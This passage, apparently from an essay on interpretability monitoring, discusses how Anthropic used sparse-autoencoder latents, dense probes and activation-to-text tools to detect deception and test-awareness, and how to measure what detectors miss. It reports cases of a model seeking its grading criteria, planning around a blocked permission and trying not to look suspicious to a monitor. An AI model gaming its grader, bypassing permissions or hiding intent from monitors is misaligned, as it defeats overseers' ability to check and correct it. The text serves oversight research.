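The review found several real problems. A latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade its work, which it eventually found. In a separate investigation, latents for secrecy were active while an early version of the model planned a way around a blocked permission, although its text didn't mention concealment. But a second tool, which translates activations into words, suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate, so the active secrecy latents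 were not enough to establish an intention to deceive. In another case, the model's visible reasoning showed that it was trying not to look suspicious, so a monitor that read only the text could have caught it.

Anthropic presents these as case studies. It reports no miss rate for this procedure and does not compare it with a dense probe. It could have made that comparison by building dense probes from the same contrasting texts and giving reviewers an equal number of transcripts flagged by each method.

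For awareness of being tested, Anthropic built a dense detector from the average difference between activations on prompts that mention a test and prompts that don't. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the results of the tool that translates activations into words. Nobody knows for certain when the model believed it was being tested, so the disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong. The translation tool can also invent details. As a control, Anthropic applied it to about 2,700 of the model's turns in ordinary coding work and found signs of unspoken awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. In simulated test scenarios, 7.6% of turns showed some awareness, most of it unspoken. The comparison suggests that the tool raises few false alarms on coding work, but Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes.

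By July, Anthropic was relying on a different method, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. An automated investigator read descriptions of the model's activations, looking for cases where the model's internal state didn't match its stated reasoning. The descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder, which produces sentences instead of a list of latents. In one expense-checking task, the descriptions referred to a lenient grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned. But Anthropic used this method on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The results therefore can't show how many problems those monitors missed, and the analysis doesn't compare the method with a dense probe.

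It isn't confirmed whether OpenAI or Google used latents to look for deception or awareness of being tested in their 2026 release evaluations. The commentator thezvi complains in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's system cards are much shorter than Anthropic's, so OpenAI could have tried this without publishing the results.

### Measuring what a deployed detector misses

Operators can measure cost and the number of flags, and have people check whether the flags are correct. Missed cases are much harder to count. If a detector misses ten harmful conversations in a million, staff reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one. Misses are easier to count in Rakuten's task, because personal data is fairly common and a reader can usually recognise it in the text. They are harder to count for deception, because a reader may not be able to recognise a deception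 that succeeds.

A company could still compare an SAE probe with a dense probe without finding every case they missed. It could run both on the same traffic, let each flag its 1,000 highest-scoring conversations, and have people label all the flagged conversations without knowing which probe chose them. If the dense probe caught 60 harmful conversations and the SAE probe caught 50, the dense probe did better at that number of flags, however many both missed.

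Such a test might have to run for a long time. If both probes caught 40 of those conversations, then the dense probe alone caught 20 and the SAE probe alone caught 10. Two equally good detectors would split those 30 cases at least that unevenly about 10% of the time.
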